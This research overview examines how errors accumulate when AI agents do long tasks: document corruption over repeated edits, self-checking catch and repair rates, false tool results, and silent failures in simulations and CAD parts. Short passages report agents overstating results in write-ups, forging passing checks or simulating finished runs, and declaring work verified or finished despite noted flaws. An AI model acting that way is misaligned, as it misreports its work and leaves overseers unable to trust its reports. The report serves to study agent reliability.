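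Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes in which one event triggers the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored only about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The test doesn't separate the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of building a more complicated scene.

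### What accuracy on fresh inputs measures

Suppose developers test a model on thousands of separate steps, each with a short and correct history, and measure an error rate of 1%. That rate describes the start of a run. As the context grows, the error rate may rise even if the agent has made no mistakes, which would make the chance of a flawless run lower than pⁿ.

Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it leaves the chance of a flawless run unchanged but increases the number of errors in the other runs. The table compares a constant error rate of 1% with a rate that jumps to 10% after the first error and stays there. The 10% figure is illustrative.

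| Steps | Chance of no errors | Expected errors, constant 1% | Expected errors, 10% after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 91 |

A test with ten-step runs would barely distinguish the two agents, but over 1,000 steps one makes nine times as many errors as the other. Repairs could bring the error rate back down, and the checking schedule determines how quickly they must do so to keep the number of defects bounded. Correcting a file may not be enough, because the original mistake can remain in the agent's transcript. Developers can learn the error rate late in a run only by measuring it there, with the agent's own mistakes still in the history.

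## Document editing: damage over repeated edits

An error left in a file can spoil later work even if the model that made it has no record of its earlier replies. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this by having language models edit the same documents repeatedly. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, starts a new session for every edit, which rules out self-conditioning through the transcript. An earlier mistake can affect a later edit only through the document itself.

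### Edits that cancel out

Judging an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing one for every stage of a long job takes a lot of work. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its inverse. For example, the model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session, it merges them back into one file in chronological order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so any difference is damage. The test doesn't show which of the two edits caused it.

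A step here is one edit, which the researchers call an interaction, and two steps make a *round trip*. The main test chains ten round trips, each starting from the document the previous one produced. It covers 310 work environments in 52 professional fields, from crystallography to sheet music. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits, and a larger set of related files that aren't needed for the edits.

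For each field, a program breaks the document into its parts and scores its similarity to the original from 0 to 100. A recipe's score depends 40% on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while writing it as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all. The researchers describe a score of 75 as a loss of 25% of the content. This is shorthand, since the score is a weighted measure of similarity and 75 doesn't necessarily mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

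A model could get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits, and it judged that the models had attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. In 16.7%, the model carried out only part of the instruction. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### How much the models lost

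The best three of the 19 models lost an average of 25 points over 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished at 80.9, Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.1 and GPT-5.4 at 71.5. The average loss across all 19 was about 50 points.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 at the end. Python code was the only field in which most models met this standard (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose.

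The researchers gave four GPT models a basic harness that let them read and write files and run Python. In principle, a model could change a few lines and leave the rest alone. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 finished at 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without. It was already 5 points behind after one round trip, so most of the harm came early. The models often rewrote whole files by hand instead of using code. The harness required them to write something before finishing, but not to compare the new file with the old one.

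The stronger models' damage is also harder to notice. For GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models, missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss, and a reader may spot that because the document shrinks. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, missing content made up only 22–27% of the loss, and the rest came from content that was present but wrong.

A language model asked to compare the two versions would often miss such damage. Among documents that kept roughly their original length, GPT-5.4's similarity ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the specialised scores. Language-model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

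### Does the damage compound?

If every round trip preserved the same share of what was left, the score after ten round trips would be the score after one, as a fraction, raised to the tenth power. The table shows this calculation for five models.

| Model | Score after 1 round trip | Predicted after 5 | Measured after 5 | Predicted after 10 | Measured after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 85 | 86.6 | 72 | 80.9 |
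| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 74 | 79.5 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 75 | 79.4 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 64 | 62.1 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 63 | 73.3 | 39 | 64.1 |

All 19 models finished above the prediction. The gap is far larger in the longest runs, in which four GPT models went through 50 round trips. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing 5.7% of its remaining score per round trip, as it did in the first, it would have finished at about 5, but it scored 58.7. Over the last 40 round trips, it lost about 0.5% each time. All four models' scores were still falling at the end.

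A single round trip is also an unreliable way to compare models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after one round trip but finished 16 points apart. GPT-5 lost 8.5% of its score in the first round trip and then about 11.5% of what remained in each of the next two, while Kimi's losses fell from 8.9% to 5.5% and then 3.6%. Mistral Large 3 led Gemini 3 Flash by 6.4 points after one round trip, but they finished level. The first round trip did correctly identify the best three models.

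Small differences in the rate of loss lead to large differences in total damage over many edits. In a separate test in five fields, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of 10,000 tokens after one round trip. After ten, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9, widening the gap from 7 points to 31. Laban and colleagues say that document size and the number of edits "compound multiplicatively". However, the gap would have reached 41 points if losses had simply continued at the rates seen in the first round trip, so the widening doesn't show that long documents become especially easy to damage after many edits.

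Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip, which could easily be chance, but by 6.3 points after ten. If scores had kept falling at the same rates as in the first round trip, the difference after ten would have been about 2.4 points. Someone who tested only one round trip would probably have concluded that the extra files were harmless.

### Rare large losses

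Average scores decline smoothly, but the scores of individual documents do not. Laban and colleagues found that round trips in which the score fell by at least 10 points caused 80% to 98% of the total damage, depending on the model. Most other round trips left the document nearly intact. Better models had fewer of these large losses and had them later.

Large losses lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by an average of 26.6 points per run, before any later recovery. These losses occurred in only 49.7% of its runs, so the affected runs must have lost an average of about 54 points this way. The average final score of 73.1 therefore combines documents in good condition with documents the model had badly damaged.

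The test for a constant hazard used for failures also works for large losses. Claude Opus 4.6 had a large loss in 13.7% of first round trips. If that rate had stayed constant, 77% of runs (1 − 0.863¹⁰) would have had at least one large loss after ten round trips, but only 49.7% did. The next table shows how the rate changed. Each rate is the chance of a large loss in one round trip among runs that had not yet had one.

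| Model | Round trip 1 | Round trips 2–6, average | Round trips 7–10, average | Runs affected, if the first rate had held | Runs actually affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 49% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 2.7% | 77% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 78% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 14.6% | 7.3% | 80% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.5% | 10.5% | 4.7% | 87% | 61.3% |

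The rate barely changed over the first six round trips for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. It then fell by half or more for all five models. Some of these rates are based on only about 20 affected runs, so small differences between them mean little.

### Why the losses slow down

Nobody checks or repairs the documents between edits, so the discovery rate d is zero. Under the bookkeeping model from the start of this report, hidden defects should then accumulate at a steady pace. Claude Opus 4.6's score drops add up to 30.9 points per run, but its net loss was 26.9, so later edits must have accidentally restored about 4 points. That is far too little to explain the slowdown, so new damage must have arrived more slowly as the runs went on.

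Repeated edits are probably a large part of the reason. The benchmark has 2,125 edits for 310 environments, or about seven each, so most runs run out of new edits before the tenth round trip and start repeating old ones. The rate of large losses drops at about that point.

Laban and colleagues also tested repetition, using one environment from each of 50 fields. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single edit and its inverse ten times, its score fell from 94.0 after the first round trip to 87.1 after the last. When it cycled through different edits, its score fell from 94.7 to 66.9. The repeated edit did almost half of its damage in the first round trip. This makes sense if much of the damage is specific to the edit, since a conversion that drops the time zone from every calendar entry, for example, can do so only once. The researchers expect that ten different edits per document would have caused greater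 losses than the main test found.

By the end of the 100-interaction runs, GPT-5.4 had made each edit about seven times, so the low late damage rate of 0.5% comes from repeating edits that the document had already undergone. In a job that keeps introducing new kinds of edits, the model might do damage at closer to the early rate.

The documents also differ in how easily they are damaged, which can flatten an average curve, as it can in METR's data. If 71% of documents never lost anything and the other 29% lost a fifth of their remaining score in every round trip, the average would be 94.2 after one round trip, 80.5 after five and 74.1 after ten. These averages are almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6's scores, although no document in the example becomes safer over time. The real mixture must be less extreme, because half of that model's runs had a large loss.

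If some documents are more fragile than others, the rate of large losses falls fastest at the beginning, because the fragile documents are damaged early and drop out of the count. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 show this early fall. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 do not, so differences in fragility can't fully explain their losses.

Another possible explanation is that damaged documents have less left to lose. Raising the first score to a power partly accounts for this, since it assumes each round trip removes the same share of what remains. The idea explains more than that calculation does only if the most fragile content is lost first. It probably matters for GPT-5 Nano, which fell to 30.3 after one round trip and finished at 10.0. It can't explain much of the fall in the rate of first large losses, because runs that have not yet had one still have most of their content.

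Damage can also make later edits harder, which would speed up the decline. Among round trips that scored below 20, the reviewing model judged about 8% of the edits impossible because earlier errors had removed or changed the material they needed. GPT-5's heavier losses in its second and third round trips might be an example. The researchers shuffled the order of the edits, so the later ones should have been no harder on average to begin with, but chance could explain a difference of this size.

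The published scores cannot fully separate these causes. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), a paper on how to interpret tests of long tasks, argues that such a curve records what happened under one procedure, and that explaining it requires matched comparisons. Researchers could have a model make the same edit to the original document and to the damaged version left after nine round trips. If the damaged version loses a larger share of its score, earlier damage is causing new damage.

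### Scope and newer models

The results drew enough attention that Microsoft Research, where the three researchers work, published a clarification titled *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work done with little human checking. The test does not measure whether a model completes a task or satisfies a user. Laban told IT Brew, a trade publication, that the scores "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction".

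Microsoft Research also says in its clarification that the tool harness was simple, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, and the results don't contradict it, because the test deliberately left out such checks. But Microsoft Research gives no figures for how much damage these systems prevent.

The test differs from ordinary work in other ways. Few people ask a model to split a ledger and merge it again ten times. Many of the edits also restructure the whole document, which gives the model more chances to lose something than correcting a sentence would. The test is easier than real work in that the documents are short and each instruction is complete and precise. The method also excludes edits that can't be exactly reversed, such as improving the style of a report.

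The newest model tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026 and has since had successors. Final scores had risen quickly up to that point, from 14.7 for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4. Current models could therefore score much higher, so the rates in the tables above are not reliable estimates for them.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) provides related evidence on slightly newer models. It gave models broken programs whose smallest possible repair was known and measured how much else they changed. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, produced a working program 82% of the time, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Many other strong models also rewrote more than they needed to. If a program passes its tests, these extra changes are not necessarily defects, but they create more opportunities for new defects and give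 reviewers more to check.

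## Agents that check their own work: what they catch and repair

DELEGATE-52 did not require models to compare an edited document with the original. Agents can often check their work as they go by running a program, opening a file or querying a database. An error can still survive if the agent never checks the faulty part, if the check fails to reveal the error, or if the agent finds the error but fails to repair it. The success rate of the finished work doesn't show which of these happened.

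### Ten agents on Terminal-Bench

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the three stages separately. Ten models each attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times. In these tasks, agents type commands into a computer terminal, for example to complete an unfinished mathematical proof so that it compiles. Three language models read the log of each run and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands up to that point and ran the benchmark's official grader on the result to find out whether the solution was already right before the agent checked it.

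The agents checked 99.5% of their first complete solutions, although their instructions did not tell them to. Even confirming that a file existed counted as a check. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks detected errors in only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of those. An error counted as detected if the check's output clearly showed it, even if the agent overlooked it at first. Some errors may therefore have gone unrepaired because the agent misread the output.

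| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Wrong and undetected, share of all first solutions | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 25% | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 25% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 26% | 79% |
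| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 25% | 57% |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their errors. One likely reason is that weak models make more obvious mistakes, such as programs that don't run, but the study doesn't compare the kinds of error. The fifth column shows the share of all first solutions that were wrong and passed the check, which is the share of wrong first solutions multiplied by the miss rate. It lies between 21% and 30% for all ten models, although the share of wrong first solutions ranges from 51% to 88%. The stronger models made fewer errors that their checks could detect and repaired more of those they detected, but they were hardly better at avoiding errors that got past the first check.

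Some of those errors did not last until the end. Success rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first solution and the last, but repairs of errors found in the first round of checks account for only about 18.5 points. In the remaining cases, the agent must have fixed the error later, unless the language models reading the logs marked the first solution as complete too early. All three models agreed on exactly when the first solution was complete in 74% of runs.

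A passed check was weak evidence that a solution was right. Only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct, mainly because so few first solutions were correct. If an agent used equally good checks on steps that are right 99% of the time, 99.6% of the steps that passed would be right, but only about 6% of the alarms would point to real errors. This assumes a false-alarm rate of 10%, because the checks on Terminal-Bench passed about 90% of correct solutions. Error signals were highly reliable on Terminal-Bench, but they wouldn't be in a long run with a low error rate, where the agent would spend most of its repair effort on work that was already correct.

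### When checking helps and when it does harm

Needless repairs matter if they can break things. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula that includes this risk. Let p be the per-step accuracy without checking, c the catch rate, r the share of caught errors that the agent repairs, and f the false-alarm rate. The breakage rate b is the chance that an agent damages a correct step when it responds to a false alarm. Per-step accuracy with checking is then

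p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The first term counts the correct steps that stay correct, and the second counts the wrong steps that the agent catches and repairs. Checking helps only if the agent repairs more steps than it breaks, which means (1 − p)cr must be greater than pfb.

The table shows how the result depends on the false-alarm rate for an agent with p = 0.99, c = 0.6 and r = 0.5, assuming that one false alarm in ten leads the agent to break something.

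| Checking | Accuracy per step | Chance that 100 steps all end up right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 37% |
| With 1% false alarms | 99.2% | 45% |
| With 10% false alarms | 98.3% | 18% |

If the agent wrongly flags 1% of its correct steps, it repairs 3 steps in every 1,000 and breaks about 1. If it wrongly flags 10%, it still repairs 3 but breaks about 10. At that false-alarm rate, checking helps only if fewer than 3% of false alarms lead to damage. A check that harms a reliable agent can still help a less reliable one. If the agent were right only 90% of the time, it could break a third of the correct steps it tried to fix and still repair as many steps as it broke.

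The formula also shows how much checking can achieve at best. The error rate that remains is

1 − p' = (1 − p)(1 − cr) + pfb

If checking raises no false alarms, the share of errors it removes is the share the agent catches multiplied by the share of those it repairs. The average rates on Terminal-Bench are 0.61 and 0.49, so checking would remove about 30% of errors. An agent that makes 10 errors in 1,000 steps would still leave about 7, and it could run about 1.4 times as long as it could without checking, with the same chance of finishing without a defect.

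Dastidar measured c, r and f in a spreadsheet system sold by Leni, the company he founded and runs. Claude Opus 4.6 edited each workbook, a separate program recalculated the formulas, and a small model trained for the purpose compared the new values with the instructions. The loop ran on 397 tasks. The small model flagged 8 workbooks, all of which contained errors, and the system repaired 6. The small model approved the other 389, of which 32 were wrong. This gives c = 8/40 = 0.20, r = 6/8 = 0.75 and f = 0/357. Because there were no false alarms, b could not be measured. The loop removed 15% of the errors and raised the success rate by 1.5 points. The system's prompts and software had already added 9.5 points over Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

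The system had more to gain from better detection than from better repair. If the small model had caught all 40 errors and the repair rate had stayed at 75%, the system would have rescued 30 tasks instead of 6. Perfect repair with the existing catch rate would have rescued 8.

Dastidar's rates are for whole tasks, but the formula applies to single steps. It predicts that checking matters more as the number of steps grows, which Dastidar says his data do not test. The formula assumes that the agent repairs an error before any later step uses the result, and that all errors are equally easy to catch. If a check can't reveal certain errors, repeating it won't help much.

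Some evidence suggests that a separate checker works better. When Dastidar had Claude Opus 4.6 compare the values in its own workbooks, instead of using the small model, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. He suggests that a model tends to rationalise what it has just written. But this was a single run, and the small model was also specially trained, so the difference could come from its independence or its training.

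Training can also make agents better at checking their own work. Luo and colleagues let three Qwen3.5 models work until they had a complete solution, then had the stronger GLM-5.2 take over to check and repair it. They trained the Qwen models on the successful continuations. Final success rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. On average, 5.5 points of the gain came from better first solutions and 7.2 came from what the models did afterwards. Fewer than 2% of the trained models' runs went from a correct first solution to a wrong final one, but fewer than a quarter of the runs had a correct first solution.

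### Defects that the task description doesn't mention

An agent that tests everything in its instructions can still miss a problem that the instructions leave out. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, built a benchmark called Foresight-SWE to measure this. It contains 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source software projects. The first change in each pair did what it was meant to but introduced a defect, which the second change fixed a median of 88 days later.

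The agent receives a description of the task and the code as it was before the first change, but no information about the later defect. The researchers then run the original task's tests and the tests that the developers wrote when they fixed the defect.

On average, eleven models completed the original task in 60.7% of cases, but they completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. The best, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5%. One task was to change the order of two operations in a Python library. The new order made the program read a certain kind of list twice, and such a list is empty the second time. A one-line change prevents this, but all eleven models missed it.

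Five models repaired these defects in 91.2% of cases when given a description of the defect. When doing the original tasks, the same five had both finished the task and avoided the defect in only 19.9% of cases. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second also counts unfinished tasks as failures. But even in the original tasks they completed, the models avoided the defect only about 27% of the time.

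The benchmark includes only cases where human developers introduced a defect and their reviewers missed it. The results therefore don't show that agents are worse than people, and the 14.8% figure doesn't measure how often agents introduce defects in ordinary work.

Patel and colleagues got mixed results when they asked an agent to take more care. They tried a prompt telling it to consider unstated edge cases and, separately, had it review and repair its finished code.

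| Model | Setting | Original task completed | Completed and later defect avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| | Prompt about edge cases | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| | Self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| | Prompt about edge cases | 75.5% | 32.5% |
| | Self-review | 68.4% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Standard | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| | Prompt about edge cases | 44.8% | 13.7% |
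| | Self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% |

Self-review helped all three models avoid more of the later defects, but it also made them fail more of the original tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.7 points on the combined measure and lost 14.6 on the original task. The formula's b is meant to capture this kind of damage, but the formula assumes that an agent can break a step only if the step was correct and the alarm was false. It therefore misses a case in which the edge-case prompt led Claude Opus 5 to anticipate the real defect, but the model also made extra clean-up changes and broke the original task.

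### Evidence that agents already had

Sometimes the log already contains the information that would expose an error, so the agent doesn't need a new check. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them (72%), an observation or message contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of these 60 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

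An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. The agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by changing the plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. In a typical case, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief, so the agents ended up in the same loop.

The sample includes only failed runs, which makes these figures look worse than agents' general record. It leaves out runs in which an agent noticed contrary evidence and went on to complete the task, so the 88% is not the share of all contrary evidence that agents ignore. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that no response fully worked. Claude annotated the logs. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it in 59% of those runs. The study reports no such comparison for the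 labels on contrary evidence. In more than half of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced the final answer. The agents in those runs might otherwise have used the evidence later.

The findings suggest that more checking isn't always the remedy. An agent that has overlooked a contradiction may instead need to reread its log with a particular claim in mind. Rahman and colleagues found a similar weakness in single agents. In 38.5% of runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. Without an error message, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

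### False results from tools

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted wrong information in nine e-commerce workflows, such as recommending products or suggesting topics for a live video, to learn how agents respond to it. They cut off records of real workflow runs at a chosen point and let an agent continue from there. Each of the 167 test cases has three versions: one where the value at that point is correct, one where it is plausible but wrong, and one with an obvious failure such as an error message. A plausible but wrong value might label a viewer who watches local football as interested in blockchain, because one of the videos mentioned digital fan tokens.

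Across ten models, success averaged about 79% with the correct value (range 72% to 83%), 33% with the silently wrong one (28% to 40%), and 54% with an obvious failure (51% to 56%). If we treat the obvious failure as a case where the agent knows there is a problem, the missing warning accounts for about 21 of the 46 percentage points lost to silent errors. The other 25 are lost even with a warning, so detection alone would recover less than half of the loss.

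The agents noticed the wrong value in 21% to 34% of runs, counting only runs where the agent both identified a problem and acted on it. The simplest remedy was to call the same tool again, since the tools no longer returned the planted error, but agents did this in only about 9% of runs. When agents noticed a problem, they succeeded in 66% of the runs where they called the tool again and 39% of the runs where they didn't.

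About a third of the agents that had noticed the problem still failed after a second call. The researchers read some of the failed agents' logs and found agents that obtained usable information and then lost it. One reconstructed the correct times of some comments and used them in its next call, but then redefined the period it was supposed to examine and chose the wrong comment. Others added claims that the corrected data didn't support.

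Zhang and colleagues also told three models to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. The models detected more errors and repeated tool calls more often, but their success rates improved only a little. GLM-5.2 more than tripled its rate of repeated calls, while Claude Opus 4.8 detected more errors without completing any more tasks.

Agents noticed wrong numbers in 34% of runs but categories at the wrong level, such as one that was too broad, in only 10%. A wrong category may look odd only to someone who remembers the rest of the case. Agents noticed errors planted early more often than late ones, yet the early errors led to lower success, perhaps because more of the later work depended on them.

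Real tools can be harder to deal with than these. A database with a wrong entry will return the same wrong entry on the second call, so the agent needs another source to find the error. Similarly, an engineering model that passes a good test may need a different kind of check.

### Reports that overstate the result

People who delegate long jobs often read only the agent's final report, so an error that the report conceals can last longer than one it discloses. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training method for language models. The test compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but their best method achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Their write-ups overstated what they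 had achieved.

Agents can also fake the evidence behind a report. Rahman and colleagues found runs in which agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. This happened mostly in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic test could expose the fake. A reader of such a report would need to rerun the work or inspect the files, because the agent's account of its checks is unreliable.

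## Engineering models that run but are wrong

Agents that check their own software catch only some of their errors. To count the rest, researchers need another source for the right answer. In two studies from November 2026, researchers had such a source and counted *silent failures*, which are finished results that look normal but are wrong. In one study, agents built simulations of factories, and researchers compared the simulations with models of their own. In the other, agents designed mechanical parts, and a program measured each part against its specification.

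### Thirty wrong factory models

A factory simulation follows parts as they move between machines, queues and workers, and predicts quantities such as hourly output. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 short descriptions of 18 modelling tasks, ranging from a single machine to real production lines. The agents usually took about two minutes to build a simulation.

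The researchers had built a reference model for each task. They counted an agent's model as correct if its output and utilisation were within 5% of the reference, and its queue lengths and waiting times within 15%. Of 243 attempts, 207 were correct and 6 ran out of tokens. The other 30 produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers.

The simulator has a gate that builds each model, runs it briefly and rejects it if it crashes or gets stuck. All 30 wrong models passed. The researchers then wrote eight behavioural checks. One tests that no parts vanish, and another tests that the model obeys Little's law, the relation used earlier to count hidden defects.

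| Mistake | Wrong models | Flagged by the gate | Flagged by the behavioural checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator counted as busy during a break | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Demand doubled twice | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong time unit | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Priority rule added without being asked for | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Forklift handling modelled differently | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 0 | 16 |

The behavioural checks flagged 53% of the wrong models and 10% of the correct ones (21 of 207). The 53% is probably too optimistic, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they wrote the checks. A single check found all 15 operator mistakes. The only other flag on a wrong model was a coincidence. That model used the wrong time unit, but it was flagged because the short test run made Little's law appear to fail. The checks detected none of the other 15 mistakes, which produced models that were internally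 consistent but answered a different question from the one in the task.

In the operator mistake, the agent stopped two machines for the operator's break but left the operator assigned to a half-finished part. The simulator counted the break as work, so the operator seemed busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. Output and queue lengths were still correct.

Both AI models made this mistake, in 15 of 18 attempts at the task. If we picked two of those attempts at random, both would be wrong 69% of the time, and comparing them would not expose the error. The agents did worse on the demand task. Its description said that demand "has doubled", but the engineering model they had to modify already included the increase, and they doubled it again in all nine attempts.

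A clearer task description may prevent some shared mistakes. When Opus 5.5 wrote the operator task's model in ordinary Python, all three attempts were correct. The instructions for that version defined "busy" as working on a part, which left little room for counting breaks as busy time.

### An error in the experts' model

The researchers also had Opus 5.5 rebuild a published simulation of a welding workshop for offshore wind turbine foundations. The original, built by experts, predicted 4.84 working days per foundation. The agent wrote three Python models separately, and they predicted 5.11 to 5.14 days, about 6% more.

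Because all three differed from the original by a similar amount, the researchers examined the original stage by stage. They found that it reserved a crane in the wrong part of the building during one assembly step. The corrected original predicts 4.98 days. Nine new models that the agent built from a corrected description all came within 0.4% of that figure. The researchers had also changed two other rules in the description to match the original, which probably explains some of this agreement.

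The three Python models had agreed with one another to within 1%, but they were also wrong. The agent had built them from a description that contained the same crane error, so their predictions were about 3% too high. Because models can share a mistake, their agreement hid the error. Only their disagreement with the original, which meant that at least one model had to be wrong, led anyone to look for it.

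### Mechanical parts that fail their specifications

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 13 tasks in computer-aided design. The agents wrote code to generate a part, such as a plate with four holes, and a program measured the part's dimensions, holes and volume. A silent failure was a valid solid that the agent declared finished although it failed at least one test.

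Each model attempted each task three times under three arrangements. It worked without measurements, had to see the measurements of its final part before declaring it finished, or played every role in a team where a separate checker made the final decision.

| Arrangement | Attempts | Correct parts | Declared finished | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measurements | 156 | 100 | 153 | 22 |
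| Measurements before finishing | 156 | 121 | 126 | 5 |
| Separate checker | 156 | 96 | 89 | 4 |

The checker had few silent failures, but it withheld approval from 11 correct parts, and 53 of the team's attempts never produced a valid solid. Of the seven final parts that were valid but wrong, it stopped three and approved four. These counts don't measure its full catch rate, because they leave out any errors it caught in earlier versions that the team then repaired.

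Measurements seem to help most when the agent has to look at them. In another test, agents received the same measurements but could declare a part finished before seeing those of its final version, and they had 14 silent failures instead of 5. The difference is only marginally significant, and two of the four models in this test were run three months later than the rest.

The agents' stated confidence gave little warning of silent failures. Across all 31 silent failures, it averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 and never fell below 0.60. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 noted in its final reply that a hole was half the required depth (15 mm instead of 30 mm), but still declared the part finished, with a confidence of 0.60.

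The researchers' own tests also missed errors. They accepted a plate whose holes were only 5 mm deep, although the plate was 8 mm thick and the holes should have gone through it. After a critical engineering review, the researchers added tests for properties such as hole depth and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. The stricter tests identified 48 silent failures in the regraded collection, 17 of which (35%) the original tests had missed.

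The stricter tests were sometimes too strict. One of the three authors, a mechanical engineer, judged 81 parts without seeing the program's verdicts. Of the 31 silent failures in the table, 13 involved an L-shaped bracket whose description could be read in two ways. The engineer accepted 9 of those 13 and 3 of the other 18. Without the bracket, the three arrangements have 16, 2 and 0 silent failures in 144 attempts each, so measuring still helps.

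### Planting known defects

Most real projects have neither a reference model nor a complete set of tests. A team can still estimate a check's miss rate by planting known defects and counting how many the check finds. Harlan Mills proposed this for software in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001).

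Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted defects, along with 30 natural ones. The estimated catch rate is 75%, so the estimated number of natural defects is 30 / 0.75 = 40, and about 10 remain unfound. This works only if planted defects are as hard to find as natural ones.

Planted bugs are often easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed hardware designs written as code. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted bugs in the same designs. An estimate based on the planted bugs would therefore put the number of missed real bugs at about 9, a third of the true number. One likely reason is that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, whereas the real bugs were part of code that a language model had generated to look right.

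*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found a similar problem with fuzzers, tools that look for bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The fuzzers found planted bugs efficiently but missed some natural bugs that earlier work had discovered. The planted bugs tended to lie on the program's main path, which made the results misleading.

The factory study shows that planted defects can mislead in either direction. It planted 45 defects in correct models. The gate caught 4, all missing connections that stopped a production line. The behavioural checks caught 11, and comparison with the reference models caught 32. All three methods missed at least 9.

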